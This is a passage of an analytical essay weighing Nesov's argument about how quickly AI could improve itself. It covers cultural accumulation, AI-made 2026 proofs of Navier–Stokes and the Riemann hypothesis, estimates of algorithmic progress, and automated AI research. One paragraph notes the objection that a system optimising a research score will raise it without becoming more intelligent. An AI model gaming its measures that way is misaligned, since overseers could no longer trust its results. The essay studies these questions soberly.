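| Slow learner with a longer reach | 12 | 60 | 0.3 | 5.7 |
| Fast learner | 2 | 1 | 0.3 | 37.5 |
| Fast learner, one week of experiments per step | 2 | 1 | 7 | 4 |

Thinking ten times faster adds about 1% for the slow learner. Cutting T to a day makes the same AI almost 38 times as fast as the human field, and faster thinking then helps a lot.

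Two of the rows raise problems for Nesov's argument. If every step needs a week of experiments, even an AI that learns overnight is only four times as fast as people, so his first premise applies best to inventions that depend more on thought than on laboratory time. The row with the longer reach is a bigger problem, because a slow learner overtakes humanity as soon as it can get further in one cycle than people would in the same time, and a human field does not advance far in two months. An AI that could make a year of the field's progress in one cycle would be almost six times as fast as people, without any lasting learning. Nesov's claim that slow learners have no significant advantage therefore requires d to be small.

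### What human culture suggests

Research on human evolution supports the idea that people owe their technology more to accumulated knowledge than to individual cleverness. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich illustrates this with lost explorers. In 1861 Burke and Wills wasted away in the Australian interior while eating nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people knew how to prepare safely. The explorers were presumably no less intelligent than the Yandruwandha, but they couldn't work out in a few weeks what many generations had learned.

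In 2004 Henrich proposed a formula for when a population's skills grow. Everyone in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the old one. A typical copy falls short by an amount α, but the copies vary with a spread β, and a lucky or inventive few surpass the original. With N learners, average skill changes in each generation by

Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

If α is nine times β, a population needs about 4,500 learners just to keep the technology it has. Henrich used the formula to explain why people in Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from the mainland more than 10,000 years ago, seem to have given up bone tools and fishing. Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued in 2016 that the wider evidence doesn't support such a link between population size and technology, so Tasmania is weak evidence for the formula. But the formula is still useful for thinking about copies and generations.

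Copies of an AI model inherit everything in the weights exactly, so α is zero for trained skills. Going from 10,000 learners to 100,000 then raises the gain per generation from 9.8β to 12.1β, about a quarter. Fitting ten times as many generations into the same period multiplies the gain over that period by ten. This supports Nesov's view that shortening the cycle helps far more than running more copies in parallel. For written notes, however, α is not zero and could be large.

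How much teaching helps seems to depend on the skill. In 2009, Christine Caldwell and Ailsa Millen had chains of volunteers build paper aeroplanes, each learning from those before. The planes improved along the chain whether people could watch the builders, inspect the finished planes or only hear advice. In 2015, Thomas Morgan and colleagues ran a similar experiment on chipping sharp flakes from flint, the oldest known human technology. Learners gained little from finished flakes or silent demonstrations and more from teaching, especially when the teacher could talk. The finished object can therefore be enough to pass on an easy skill, but learning even a fairly simple craft can depend on good teaching.

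Learning agents can also accumulate culture, at least in simple simulated worlds. In 2024 Jonathan Cook and colleagues trained agents on tasks such as visiting several goals in the right order, and let each generation observe the previous one while exploring for itself. In one version the agents passed on what they had found while their weights stayed fixed, and in another each generation learned by updating its weights. Agents in both versions did better than agents with the same total experience in a single lifetime. The fixed-weight result is slight evidence against Nesov's view, but what those agents passed on was closer to directions than to a new concept.

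### Content or design

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects a long argument between Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky, mostly from 2008, that centred on where the power of a mind comes from. Hanson, an economist, imagined a company called UberTool that would secretly use its tools to improve its tools until it could dominate the world economy. He thought Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this. Engelbart understood in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. But these tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools themselves, and by the early 1970s the team had lost most of its funding.

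Hanson concluded that a few key insights are rarely enough to make a tool useful. Most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users. He took the same view of AI. He thought AI systems learned slowly mainly because they knew so little, so he admired Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. If an AI's power comes from what it knows, a single AI can't easily get far ahead of everyone else.

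Yudkowsky put more weight on the design of the mind. He listed "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes its own input or changes its structure, among the factors that could let one competitor pull far ahead. Engelbart's mouse improved the office but didn't change the brains of the people working there. Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood the term "recursivity".

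Language models count somewhat against both sides. Their abilities come from an enormous stock of human content, as Hanson might have hoped, but one fairly simple learning method absorbed it from text, without anyone entering it by hand. Nesov in effect accepts Hanson's emphasis on accumulated content and adds that a mind of the right design could accumulate it by itself. Strong continual learning would give an AI a great deal of recursivity.

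When the AI researcher Richard Ngo and Yudkowsky returned to the subject in late 2021, Ngo gave a reason to expect AI to develop more smoothly than people had. He argued that culture was a sharp threshold for humans partly because they had no other intelligent species to learn it from, while AI can learn ours. Yudkowsky answered that human brains can't grow or merge, whereas an AI could far more plausibly run more of itself. Ngo's point explains how quickly models have caught up with human knowledge. It gives less reason to expect smooth development beyond that knowledge, where an AI has nobody else's culture to copy.

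### Accumulating through shared text

The most serious difficulty for Nesov's argument is that human culture accumulates largely in writing. Physicists today know far more than Newton did, though their brains are no better. If people can build on earlier discoveries this way, then thousands of AI agents with fixed weights might chain their own discoveries through shared papers, code and proofs, and d could become very large.

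The comparison leaves out how learning changes the readers. A physics student spends years solving problems before being able to understand a research paper, and this practice changes the student's brain. Even trained scientists often can't learn a new technique from written accounts alone. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of gas laser. He found none that had succeeded using only written accounts. The laboratories that succeeded had personal contact with people who had built one. Yudkowsky made a more sweeping claim in the 2021 conversation, that real science passes from mentor to student and that institutions without such lineages produce papers but little progress.

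Code and formal proofs avoid much of this problem because people and AIs can use them without understanding how they work. A programmer can call a library that compresses video without knowing the compression algorithm. Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics, checks every step of a proof, so an agent can apply a theorem that another agent proved as long as it understands what the theorem states. In Henrich's terms, α is zero again. Shared text should therefore help AIs progress further in subjects where they can use results this way than in subjects where the next step requires knowing why the last one worked.

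### Navier–Stokes in 88 hours

Mathematics is such a subject. On 5 September 2026, AI agents at OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar problems. The problem is whether the equations of fluid flow can lead from a smooth start to infinite speeds, and the agents proved that they can when a smooth force acts on the fluid. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 agents worked at once and had the proof about 88 hours after the first of them started. They could run code and read a stored copy of the internet, and they sent each other 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens.

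That comes to 13 million tokens per agent, about as much as a hundred long books. A million-token prompt holds far less, so the agents presumably depended heavily on notes and on each other. Each agent also sent about 270 messages, or three an hour. At that rate, a chain in which each message waited for the one before would have had hundreds of links rather than millions. Even if only one link in fifty carried a new idea that the next one needed, this would be a long chain of discovery for less than four days.

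OpenAI's staff also encouraged groups of agents to try different approaches, then used the company's coding agent, Codex, to collect the most useful insights and pass them on. The group that found the proof had received such guidance, so in this case accumulating ideas through shared text worked. OpenAI switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model during the effort, but nothing suggests that this version had learned from the agents' own discoveries.

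Much of the approach behind the proof already existed. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) traces it back to 2013, when Thomas Hou and Guo Luo found that the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, can develop a singularity inside a cylinder. In his 2021 dissertation, Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed methods that didn't rely on computers or, later, on a boundary such as the cylinder's wall. By 2023 he and Diego Córdoba had built an "infinite cascade" of well-behaved solutions, stacked in layers, that together produced a singularity. Each layer needed only a smooth force, but the forces added up to a rough one, which the prize problem doesn't allow. The remaining hurdle was to build a cascade whose total force stayed smooth.

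Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had already overcome that obstacle for the Euler equations in August, with a lot of help from AI. Quomodocumque's *Finite-time blowup* reported that when they announced the result, the mathematician Terence Tao remarked that their method didn't seem far in principle from Navier–Stokes. OpenAI denies using their work, though it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

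OpenAI's agents had also solved an Euler problem of their own, one with no outside force, and the company gave this solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes. The two results may be only loosely connected. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck told reporters the Euler proof used totally different means from Buckmaster and Alpöge's, while the Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to theirs. A reasonable guess is that in the 88 hours the agents produced one or two new concepts that depended on each other and did a huge amount of technical work to make them fit.

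### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge worked on with Claude and released on 20 November 2026, tests accumulation through text on a much larger scale. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of a function that governs how the primes are distributed. The proof is a Lean library of 17 million lines, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) confirmed that several independent programs have checked it. The only library it directly depends on is Mathlib, the community's shared library of formal mathematics, so Alpöge and Claude had to supply everything else it needed. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* counts 175,187 modules, and every one except the last is used by at least one other.

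Even at ten tokens a line, the library would fill 170 prompts of a million tokens each, so no copy of Claude could have held it all in view. The models still used written results to build a structure whose parts fit together perfectly. This is evidence against the view that notes break down after a few steps.

We can't tell from the library's size how many of those steps were new ideas. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* divides the argument into 14 components and places the difficulty in one estimate about sums over primes. The proof obtains that estimate with tools number theorists already had. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports number theorist Filippo Nuccio's comment that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. The neuroscientist Tony Zador compares the approach to the chess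 computer Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov by searching much deeper than a person can. He adds in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that, as far as anyone can yet tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics.

This would be a surprise, because Tao said in March that such a problem would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. The proof may still contain one of these. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, considers it too long and rough for anyone to say yet what new ideas it contains.

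Alpöge also learned continually as he guided Claude over months of repeated attempts, and he retained what he learned from one day to the next. In August, Anthropic had reported a smaller result about the same function, which Claude found after being asked to resolve the hypothesis itself. Anthropic presented that result as a way of extending mathematicians' ideas. Between that result and the full proof, Claude may have improved, the stock of proved lemmas may have grown, or Alpöge may have become better at directing the work. Only the growth in proved lemmas would be accumulation through text alone.

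### How Nesov would probably answer

Nesov allows that the AIs of 2028–2032 may uncover low-hanging fruit, by which he means discoveries that don't require a new body of deep technique but that people would have taken longer to notice. This suggests he would probably put the Navier–Stokes proof in this category. On that view, the agents took one long step beyond a method that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already brought close to the goal. The several hundred results that OpenAI released in October, most of them from a single prompt, would show how many such steps were available from the edge of human knowledge, but not that AIs can move that edge repeatedly.

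This answer is fair about each result separately but less convincing about the sequence. The Euler result with a smooth force came in August, the Navier–Stokes result with a smooth force in September, and a stronger Navier–Stokes result, again from Buckmaster and Alpöge, in November. If each result drew on the one before, AI-assisted mathematics took three connected steps in about three months. The human steps from Hou and Luo's cylinder to the infinite cascade had taken ten years. This isn't a clean measurement of d, because people were involved throughout and the companies released better models along the way. But slow learners and people together clearly made progress much faster than the field had without AI.

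Nesov could reply that solving a problem is not the same as gaining a new skill. Tao similarly warned, in a thread reproduced in eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* (2026), that a company could solve a famous problem by an enormous private search and add almost nothing to mathematics. The loss may be smaller for AIs than for people, since AIs can keep citing a theorem that nobody understands. But they will find it harder to adapt a method that nobody understands to a problem it doesn't quite fit, and many inventions begin with that kind of adaptation.

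The 2026 results therefore weaken the idea that AI needs lasting learning to outpace humanity, but they do little to weaken the first premise. An AI with strong continual learning could share text just as well as today's models, and it would also understand what it had written the day before. Much of AI research should accumulate the way mathematics does, because anyone can run the code and small experiments produce clear scores. But deciding which strange new idea deserves a month on the largest machines is more like building the lasers Collins studied, and a shared archive may not be enough for that.

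## Whether accumulated research yields much more efficient architectures

Fast accumulation of research leads to an explosion only if large improvements remain to be found. Nesov's second premise is that an AI working through enough new technology would find architectures that get far more intelligence out of the same chips, and that each would help it discover the next. Researchers' measurements of the gains from past improvements differ widely, and since 2025 AI systems have been searching for improvements themselves.

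### What a better architecture saves

A better architecture can reduce the compute needed for training, the amount of data a model needs, or the compute needed to generate each token. Using less compute for training lets a company build the next model sooner, or a bigger one in the same time. A model that needs less data can learn from scarce data, such as a month of one laboratory's results. Using less compute per token lets the same chips run more automated researchers.

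Each saving could lead to more because those researchers look for the next one. If they find a design that needs a tenth of the training compute, the company can put the equivalent of ten times as much compute into its next model without buying more chips. Five successive discoveries of that size would be equivalent to having 100,000 times the hardware. Whether each discovery comes sooner than the last depends on how quickly the remaining ideas get harder to find, which is a question for growth models.

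The efficiency of a new architecture should be measured against a conventional network that reaches the same performance. Estimates in the literature put the gain from mixture-of-experts designs at only about a factor of two on that basis. DeepSeek-V3 uses only a few of its experts for each token, so it does about an eighteenth of the arithmetic that its full network would need. That figure overstates the saving, because a network that used all of its parameters every time would also be a better model.

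### A worked compute multiplier

The start-up Magic, which is building models for coding and AI research, published figures in September 2026 that show how to calculate a multiplier. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) compares its own models with DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the best openly available models, which has 48.9 billion active parameters and trained on 33 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb for pretraining gives

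6 × 4.89 × 10¹⁰ × 3.3 × 10¹³ ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Magic trained a model of its own with 1.58 × 10²³ FLOP and tested both on private code from its own and other start-ups' repositories. The test measures how many bits a model needs, on average, to encode each byte of text, so a lower number means better prediction. Both models scored 0.202. The multiplier is therefore

9.7 × 10²⁴ ÷ 1.58 × 10²³ ≈ 61

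Magic itself gives 48, because it reads the compute off a curve fitted to several of its runs.

Magic's multiplier over DeepSeek V4 Pro is 120 on recent computer science papers but 21 on mathematics papers. A better architecture should help about equally with most kinds of text, so this gap suggests that much of the gain comes from the choice of training data. Magic attributes the gain to tens of changes to the architecture, the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the weights), the training objective and the data, but doesn't say how much each contributed. It also chose to give less weight to subjects such as local news and sport.

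A multiplier for prediction doesn't carry over directly to solving problems. After a short round of reinforcement learning, the Magic model that had matched DeepSeek's on code solved 31% of a set of competition mathematics problems, while DeepSeek's finished model solved 65%. A Magic model with ten times the compute reached 72%. DeepSeek had presumably spent far more on reinforcement learning, so the comparison puts Magic at a disadvantage. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 predicted text about equally well after pretraining but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning.

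### How much past research gained

The best-known estimate comes from researchers at Epoch AI. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fitted a statistical model to hundreds of published language models. It found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, a gain of nearly threefold a year. From 2012 to 2023, the compute needed fell by a factor of about 22,000.

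Nesov considers this far too high as a guide to what future models will gain. He prefers to use the 2023 paper that introduced Mamba, a rival to the transformer. It compares an older and an improved transformer trained on the same text, and Nesov reads its graph as showing that the improved version needed about a fifth of the compute. He counts this as six years of progress since the original transformer, or a factor of 1.3 a year. Tripling every year would have given a factor of 729 over the same period. Six years is a little too long, since the older transformer in the paper followed the recipe of GPT-3, from 2020. Over three years, a factor of five is 1.7 a year. Nesov acknowledges that the comparison also leaves out mixtures of experts.

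He also objects more generally to multiplying one year's gain by the next. If a farm grows ten times as many apples one year, ten times as many oranges the next and ten times as many pears the year after, it does not have a thousand times as much fruit. Similarly, careful filtering of training data helps a small model but may do little for a large one that needs all the available data. A trick that raises scores on one benchmark stops counting when developers move to another.

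One reader replied that the major improvements had kept working as models grew, including the transformer and DeepMind's rule for dividing compute between parameters and data. The reader also cited published comparisons with gains of around fourfold a year, and thought they proved that gains can compound for at least three years. Nesov answered that an old improvement counts only if today's leading models would be worse without it on the tasks that matter today. Few published comparisons meet this test, but it is the right one for his second premise, because an AI that improves itself has to beat the best current design.

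Better data may account for more of the progress than better designs. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took one published model recipe and one public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained small models on the combinations. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer data gave a 12.0-fold gain and newer recipes a 3.7-fold gain, and the two gains were mostly independent. Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra had argued much the same in an essay discussed in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*.

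*I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a reply to an essay by Byrnes, describes a case that is hard to explain if progress is a series of inventions. DeepMind's Gopher matched two later families of open models, Pythia and Cerebras-GPT, on a common-sense test with roughly a tenth of their compute, yet its paper described no algorithm that obviously explained the difference.

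Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on model design was unimportant. Much of it stopped training from breaking down across thousands of chips, which made larger runs possible but doesn't show up as an efficiency gain in a small experiment. They also tested only simple benchmarks and left out synthetic data, which the leading companies use heavily.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

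Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They trained small models and removed the improvements one at a time, then all at once. Their baseline was the long short-term memory network (LSTM), the leading design for language before the transformer. All the improvements together made training 7.9 times as efficient as with the LSTM. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so their effects partly overlapped. Generous allowances for data, mixtures of experts and better ways of splitting text into tokens brought the total to about 76.

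The missing gain seems to depend on scale. When they trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes, the transformer was 7.9 times more efficient at an easy target for prediction error and 29 times more efficient at a harder one. Extending this trend to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the compute of a notable 2023 model, implies a 352-fold gain from replacing the LSTM with the early transformer. Dividing compute better between parameters and data would contribute a further factor of 3.7, and everything else 2.6. The product is about 3,400, which is 6.5 times less than 22,000 but accounts for most of it on a logarithmic scale.

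The extrapolation is very long, since their largest transformer had only 29 million parameters. Ho and colleagues had also looked for changes in how steeply performance improves with scale and found almost none. I would not settle this by choosing between the two studies' totals, but a direct comparison of two designs trained in the same way is better evidence about those designs than a regression over models that differ in many other ways.

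| Estimate | Period | Total gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, published models | 2012–2023 | 22,000 | 2.8 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated to large scale | 2012–2023 | 3,400 | 2.1 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, small scale | 2012–2023 | 76 | 1.5 |
| Patel and Han, data and recipes together | 2019–2025 | 15 | 1.6 |
| Nesov's reading of the Mamba paper | 2017–2023 | 5 | 1.3 |

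Estimates of yearly efficiency gains are higher when they include training after pretraining. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of ten times a year for the whole training process. It also reports that the compute needed to match GPT-2's prediction error fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, relaxing some of the assumptions behind such figures could change them by nearly a factor of ten.

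When a gain depends on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a company that trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer every year, with more compute each time but no other changes. Its efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but stays at a factor of two when compared with a transformer without experts.

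This matters for a self-improving AI on fixed hardware, which would get none of the gains that come from growing compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that this weakens the case for rapid progress through software alone, but thinks the effect is small. AI companies probably measure their progress every few months, and compute grows too little in that time to distort the measurement much. This would make the companies' internal figures more accurate, but not the historical figures that outsiders have to use.

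On balance, the historical record supports the second premise more than Nesov's low figure suggests. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the change from LSTM to transformer produced 72% of the efficiency gain on a logarithmic scale, though such a change happened only once in eleven years.

### What AI systems have found so far

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, has Gemini models propose changes to a program. It runs each version, scores it automatically and uses the best ones as starting points for further changes. In mathematics, it found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, which dated from 1969. It also sped up an important routine in the training of Gemini by 23%, which shortened the whole training run by 1%. An AI thus helped shorten the training of its successor, but it would take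 about 230 successive savings of that size to cut training time by a factor of ten.

ASI-Arch, which researchers in China published two months later, searched for architectures directly. Language models proposed designs, wrote the code, trained small networks and analysed the results. After 1,773 experiments and about 20,000 hours of chip time, the system had found 106 designs that beat its human-made baselines. All of them belonged to the known linear attention family, which replaces the growing key-value cache with a memory of fixed size. The margins were small, and the tests used small networks of at most a few hundred million parameters. The researchers traced about half of the successful ideas to human papers and most of the rest to the system's analysis of its own experiments. They classed less than a tenth as original.

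In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released a much simpler program called autoresearch. A coding agent edits a short training script, trains a model for five minutes and keeps the change if the model's predictions improve. Karpathy left it running for two days on a script he had already tuned by hand. It tried about 700 changes and found roughly 20 that helped, and these also helped a model twice as deep. Together they cut the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Some of them added a missing scaling factor to part of the attention mechanism and corrected poor optimizer settings. Training became 1.12 times as fast, and twenty equally good rounds would make it about ten times as fast. Later rounds would probably find less, because fewer bad settings would be left to fix.

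People have achieved much larger speed-ups on a similar task. In a public contest to train a small GPT-2-sized model to a fixed prediction error on eight chips, the record fell from 45 minutes in mid-2024 to under three minutes a year later. In June 2025 researchers at Meta asked AI agents to reproduce each record, starting from the previous one. The agents recovered no more than about a fifth of each speed-up without hints, and less than half with detailed hints. Karpathy's results suggest that agents have improved a great deal since then.

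Magic found that many changes that help small models do nothing for big ones, so a contest with tiny models can still mislead. Magic therefore tests every change on three models whose compute spans a factor of 100. But Muon, an optimizer that came out of the speed contest, also worked on a large model. The Chinese company Moonshot used a version of it to train Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. In Moonshot's tests, Muon needed about half the compute of the standard optimizer.

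These AI systems mostly tuned designs that somebody else had chosen, by finding better settings or components. A new design changes which settings and components there are to tune. ASI-Arch came closest to producing one, but even its best designs were close variants of existing networks. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as in making models run faster, and less with architectures, where checking takes many.

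The newest evidence comes from OpenAI, which in November 2026 published the prediction error of 13 models on a fixed set of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that the error fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. More compute could explain part of the acceleration. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a member of the evaluation group METR as saying that much of the recent acceleration in AI research appears to come from greater compute efficiency. If so, the slow historical averages understate the present rate. Lorica reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027, with AI contributing.

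### A faster Fourier transform

AI has already improved on one algorithm that people had studied for sixty years. The Fourier transform splits a signal into its frequencies, and engineers use it in audio compression and medical scanners. Since 1965 the standard method has needed about n log n steps for n data points. In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated algorithm that needs very slightly fewer. The next month OpenAI proved that the fewest steps possible is about n√(log n), in a standard model where a program can only add numbers and multiply them by fixed constants. A proof checker has confirmed that result.

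For a million data points, the base-2 logarithm is about 20 and its square root about 4.5, so the new formula is smaller by a factor of about 4.5. For a trillion points, the factor is still only 6.3. But such formulas leave out constant factors, and a new algorithm that does five times as much work per step would still be slower than the old one at a million points. Chips also spend much of a Fourier transform moving data, which the formula leaves out. The result therefore has no evident practical use yet, and it would hardly affect language models, which spend most of their running time multiplying matrices.

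Its relevance to Nesov's premise is indirect. Many experts thought n log n couldn't be beaten, so long study by clever people is weaker evidence of a limit than it once seemed. The improvement also went beyond tuning, since adjusting the 1965 method's settings would not have changed the formula. But mathematicians had stated the problem exactly, and nobody has stated as exactly what a better learning algorithm must do.

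### Byrnes on the brain

Byrnes thinks a far more efficient learning algorithm certainly exists, because the human brain uses one. *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) describes the human cortex as a more or less uniform learning algorithm, built from about 100 million repeating units with roughly six layers each. The design fits in a small genome. With the same design, unmodified, people later invented farming, computers and rockets, none of which had much to do with life on the African savannah. Nobody knows how the algorithm works, so AI researchers are missing at least one important idea about learning.

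Byrnes guesses that an AI with human ability and human speed could run on something like one consumer gaming card, and could also be trained on it from scratch. This would take a thousandth of the training compute that language models used in 2022. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI trained that year, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A thousandth of that is 2 × 10²² FLOP, which would take a card performing 10¹⁴ FLOP per second a little over six years.

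The figure depends heavily on how much computation the brain's activity amounts to. A 2020 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second for matching the brain's performance. Twenty years of learning would then take between 6 × 10²¹ and 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At the upper end, the brain would use more compute than GPT-4 did, and its only advantage would be needing so little data. Memory is another difficulty. A brain has on the order of 10¹⁴ synapses, while a gaming card holds about 3 × 10¹⁰ bytes, so Byrnes's guess can be right only if most of the detail in those synapses is redundant.

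An obvious objection is that if a much better method existed, somebody would have found it by now. Byrnes answered in 2025 that the Riemann hypothesis was still open despite the promise of a million-dollar prize and eternal fame, and that its proof might still turn out to be short and elegant. Mathematicians now have a proof 17 million lines long. This doesn't refute him, because a shorter proof may follow, but the example now supports his argument less. It also counts against his claim that language models will help find the next paradigm only in the way that search engines and programming tools do, because a model did most of the work on the Riemann hypothesis.

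The brain is still the best argument for a single very large jump in efficiency. The genome is small, so the brain's algorithm must be fairly short, but finding a short algorithm can still take a very long search.

### Patel on research that checks itself

Patel thinks such a search suits AI well. In 2025 he doubted that automated researchers could discover human-like learning, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he says he has changed his mind about how soon AI can take over AI research because of the recent run of results in mathematics. Critics say that AI solves stated problems but doesn't found new fields. Patel replies that this matters less in AI research, because an AI company will accept a recipe that works even without the understanding that mathematicians want.

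He gives the transformer as an example. Researchers had already seen that attention, the mechanism that lets a network look directly at any earlier word, made training easier to run in parallel. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic argues that somebody could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If so, AI is already good at this kind of discovery, which involves combining known ideas and trying many variations. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues fit this view. The modern transformer beats the LSTM by a factor of 7.9 even in runs small enough to take minutes on one current chip, so an automated search in 2015 that happened to try a transformer would have revealed its advantage.

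Patel's plan for automating pretraining research relies on progress being easy to measure. A company could reward a model for training a GPT-2-sized network to a fixed prediction error with as little compute as possible, then set thousands of copies to work on a GPT-3-sized one. It could also train them to predict whether an improvement found at 100 million parameters would still help at 10 billion.

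A leading company could easily afford the last exercise, which would cost about $38 million for a thousand graded examples. With 20 training tokens per parameter, a common ratio, the small run takes 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and the large one 1.2 × 10²². At Magic's cost of about $500,000 for 1.58 × 10²³ FLOP, the small run would cost roughly $4 and the large one $38,000. It is less certain whether judgement trained at 10 billion parameters would work at a trillion, because a design's advantage can change greatly with scale.

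Patel cites Magic to show how much room for improvement is left. As he says, Magic matched DeepSeek V4 Pro's prediction error with about half of GPT-3's compute, for around half a million dollars. The match is on the kinds of text Magic cared about, which were code, research papers and worked mathematics. Magic's latest recipe is 505 times as efficient as its late-2024 recipe, but part of that gain was catching up, because DeepSeek V4 Pro's recipe was already 5.6 times as efficient as Magic's late-2024 one. Magic doesn't report that AI found its improvements, and at least some of them came from data. The result is strong evidence that pretraining can still be made more efficient, but only weak evidence about new architectures.

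The researcher Cindy Wu objected that defining a good measure is most of the work, because a system will find ways to raise any score without becoming more intelligent. Patel replied in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that prediction error on unseen text is already a good measure. He suggested other measures that don't assume a particular design, such as how fast an AI masters a video game it has never seen. He also pointed out that researchers built the transformer for translation, but it turned out to work for nearly everything.

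The video game is the important measure for Nesov's argument. A search that rewards better prediction will find better pretraining, but the model will still learn as slowly as before once it is in use. A search for strong continual learning has to reward learning itself, which takes longer to test and is easier to fake. Nesov also doubts that better research judgement helps much if the AI can absorb its own results only when the company trains a new model. This objection is weaker when the research consists of small experiments, whose numerical results any copy of the AI can read, than when it produces a theory the AI would have to master.

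### Where the gains could stop

Some gains have obvious ceilings. If a program uses a chip at half its theoretical speed, no amount of research can do better than double it. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes puts improvements tied to particular hardware into this group, and adds that it takes a lot of work just to stay in the same place as chips change. Cunningham and colleagues describe a related limit. Suppose total efficiency A depends on two processes whose costs add up:

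1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

If the two processes use equal resources at first and AI eliminates the resources needed for the second, total efficiency only doubles. Further progress then depends on the first process, which AI may be unable to improve. This result has been called a growth spurt.

A new paradigm could remove such a ceiling, but current AI may be unable to find one. Charlie O'Neill, who works on model training at Baseten, raised this possibility on a panel that Patel hosted in September 2026. According to Zhang's report, *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from RSI?"), O'Neill asked how far today's methods are from the best learner a chip could run. He distinguished research with a clear target from open-ended science, in which nobody can specify the target beforehand. His example was the move from DeepMind's attempt to reach intelligence through games to Alec Radford's choice at OpenAI to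 predict the next token of a large body of text, a target that optimizing game scores would not have led to.

A commenter on Nesov's post accepts that the next paradigm will come but doubts that another will follow. In the commenter's scenario, researchers learn how the brain works and apply the lessons to chips, producing a mild superintelligence. That superintelligence then looks for a further jump and either fails to find one or proves that none exists. A search can end in such a proof. OpenAI's proof about the Fourier transform, for example, rules out any faster method in the same model of computation.

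The brain is evidence that one jump in efficiency is possible, but it doesn't settle whether a series of them is. There is some reason to expect further gains, because evolution had to build a learner that runs on 20 watts, fits through a birth canal and uses cells that fire a hundred times a second. The best algorithm under those conditions is unlikely to also be the best for chips. But nobody knows whether the remaining gain is a factor of two or a million, and it would have to be closer to a million for jumps to come "again and again", in Nesov's phrase.

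However, a single jump would be enough to end the slow regime. The data centre in Nesov's estimate of memory costs has 400,000 GB300 chips, each performing about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. If Byrnes is right that 10¹⁴ FLOP per second is enough for a human-level mind, the chips could run ten million such minds at human speed, or 100,000 at a hundred times human speed, and all of them could learn from their work.

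## How current methods build the next model, and what limits their speed

Until somebody finds such a design, AI companies improve their models by building new ones with the methods they already have. Nesov expects AI to take over this work between 2028 and 2032, but he expects the loop to stay slow even then. Whether he is right depends mostly on which steps take the longest.

### One turn of the loop

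Suppose a chip maker releases a processor with its own programming language, and a model's customers start asking for programs in it. The model finished training before the language existed, so it does badly. With present methods, a company would fix this roughly as follows:

1. It finds the gap, from complaints or by having another model read through failed sessions.
2. People or a model write tasks, such as thousands of small programs to produce in the new language. Each task comes with a grader that compiles the program, runs it and checks the output.
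3. They test the tasks and throw out any that are impossible or whose grader accepts wrong answers.
4. The company adds the tasks to its RLVR training, using either its current base model or a new one fresh from pretraining.
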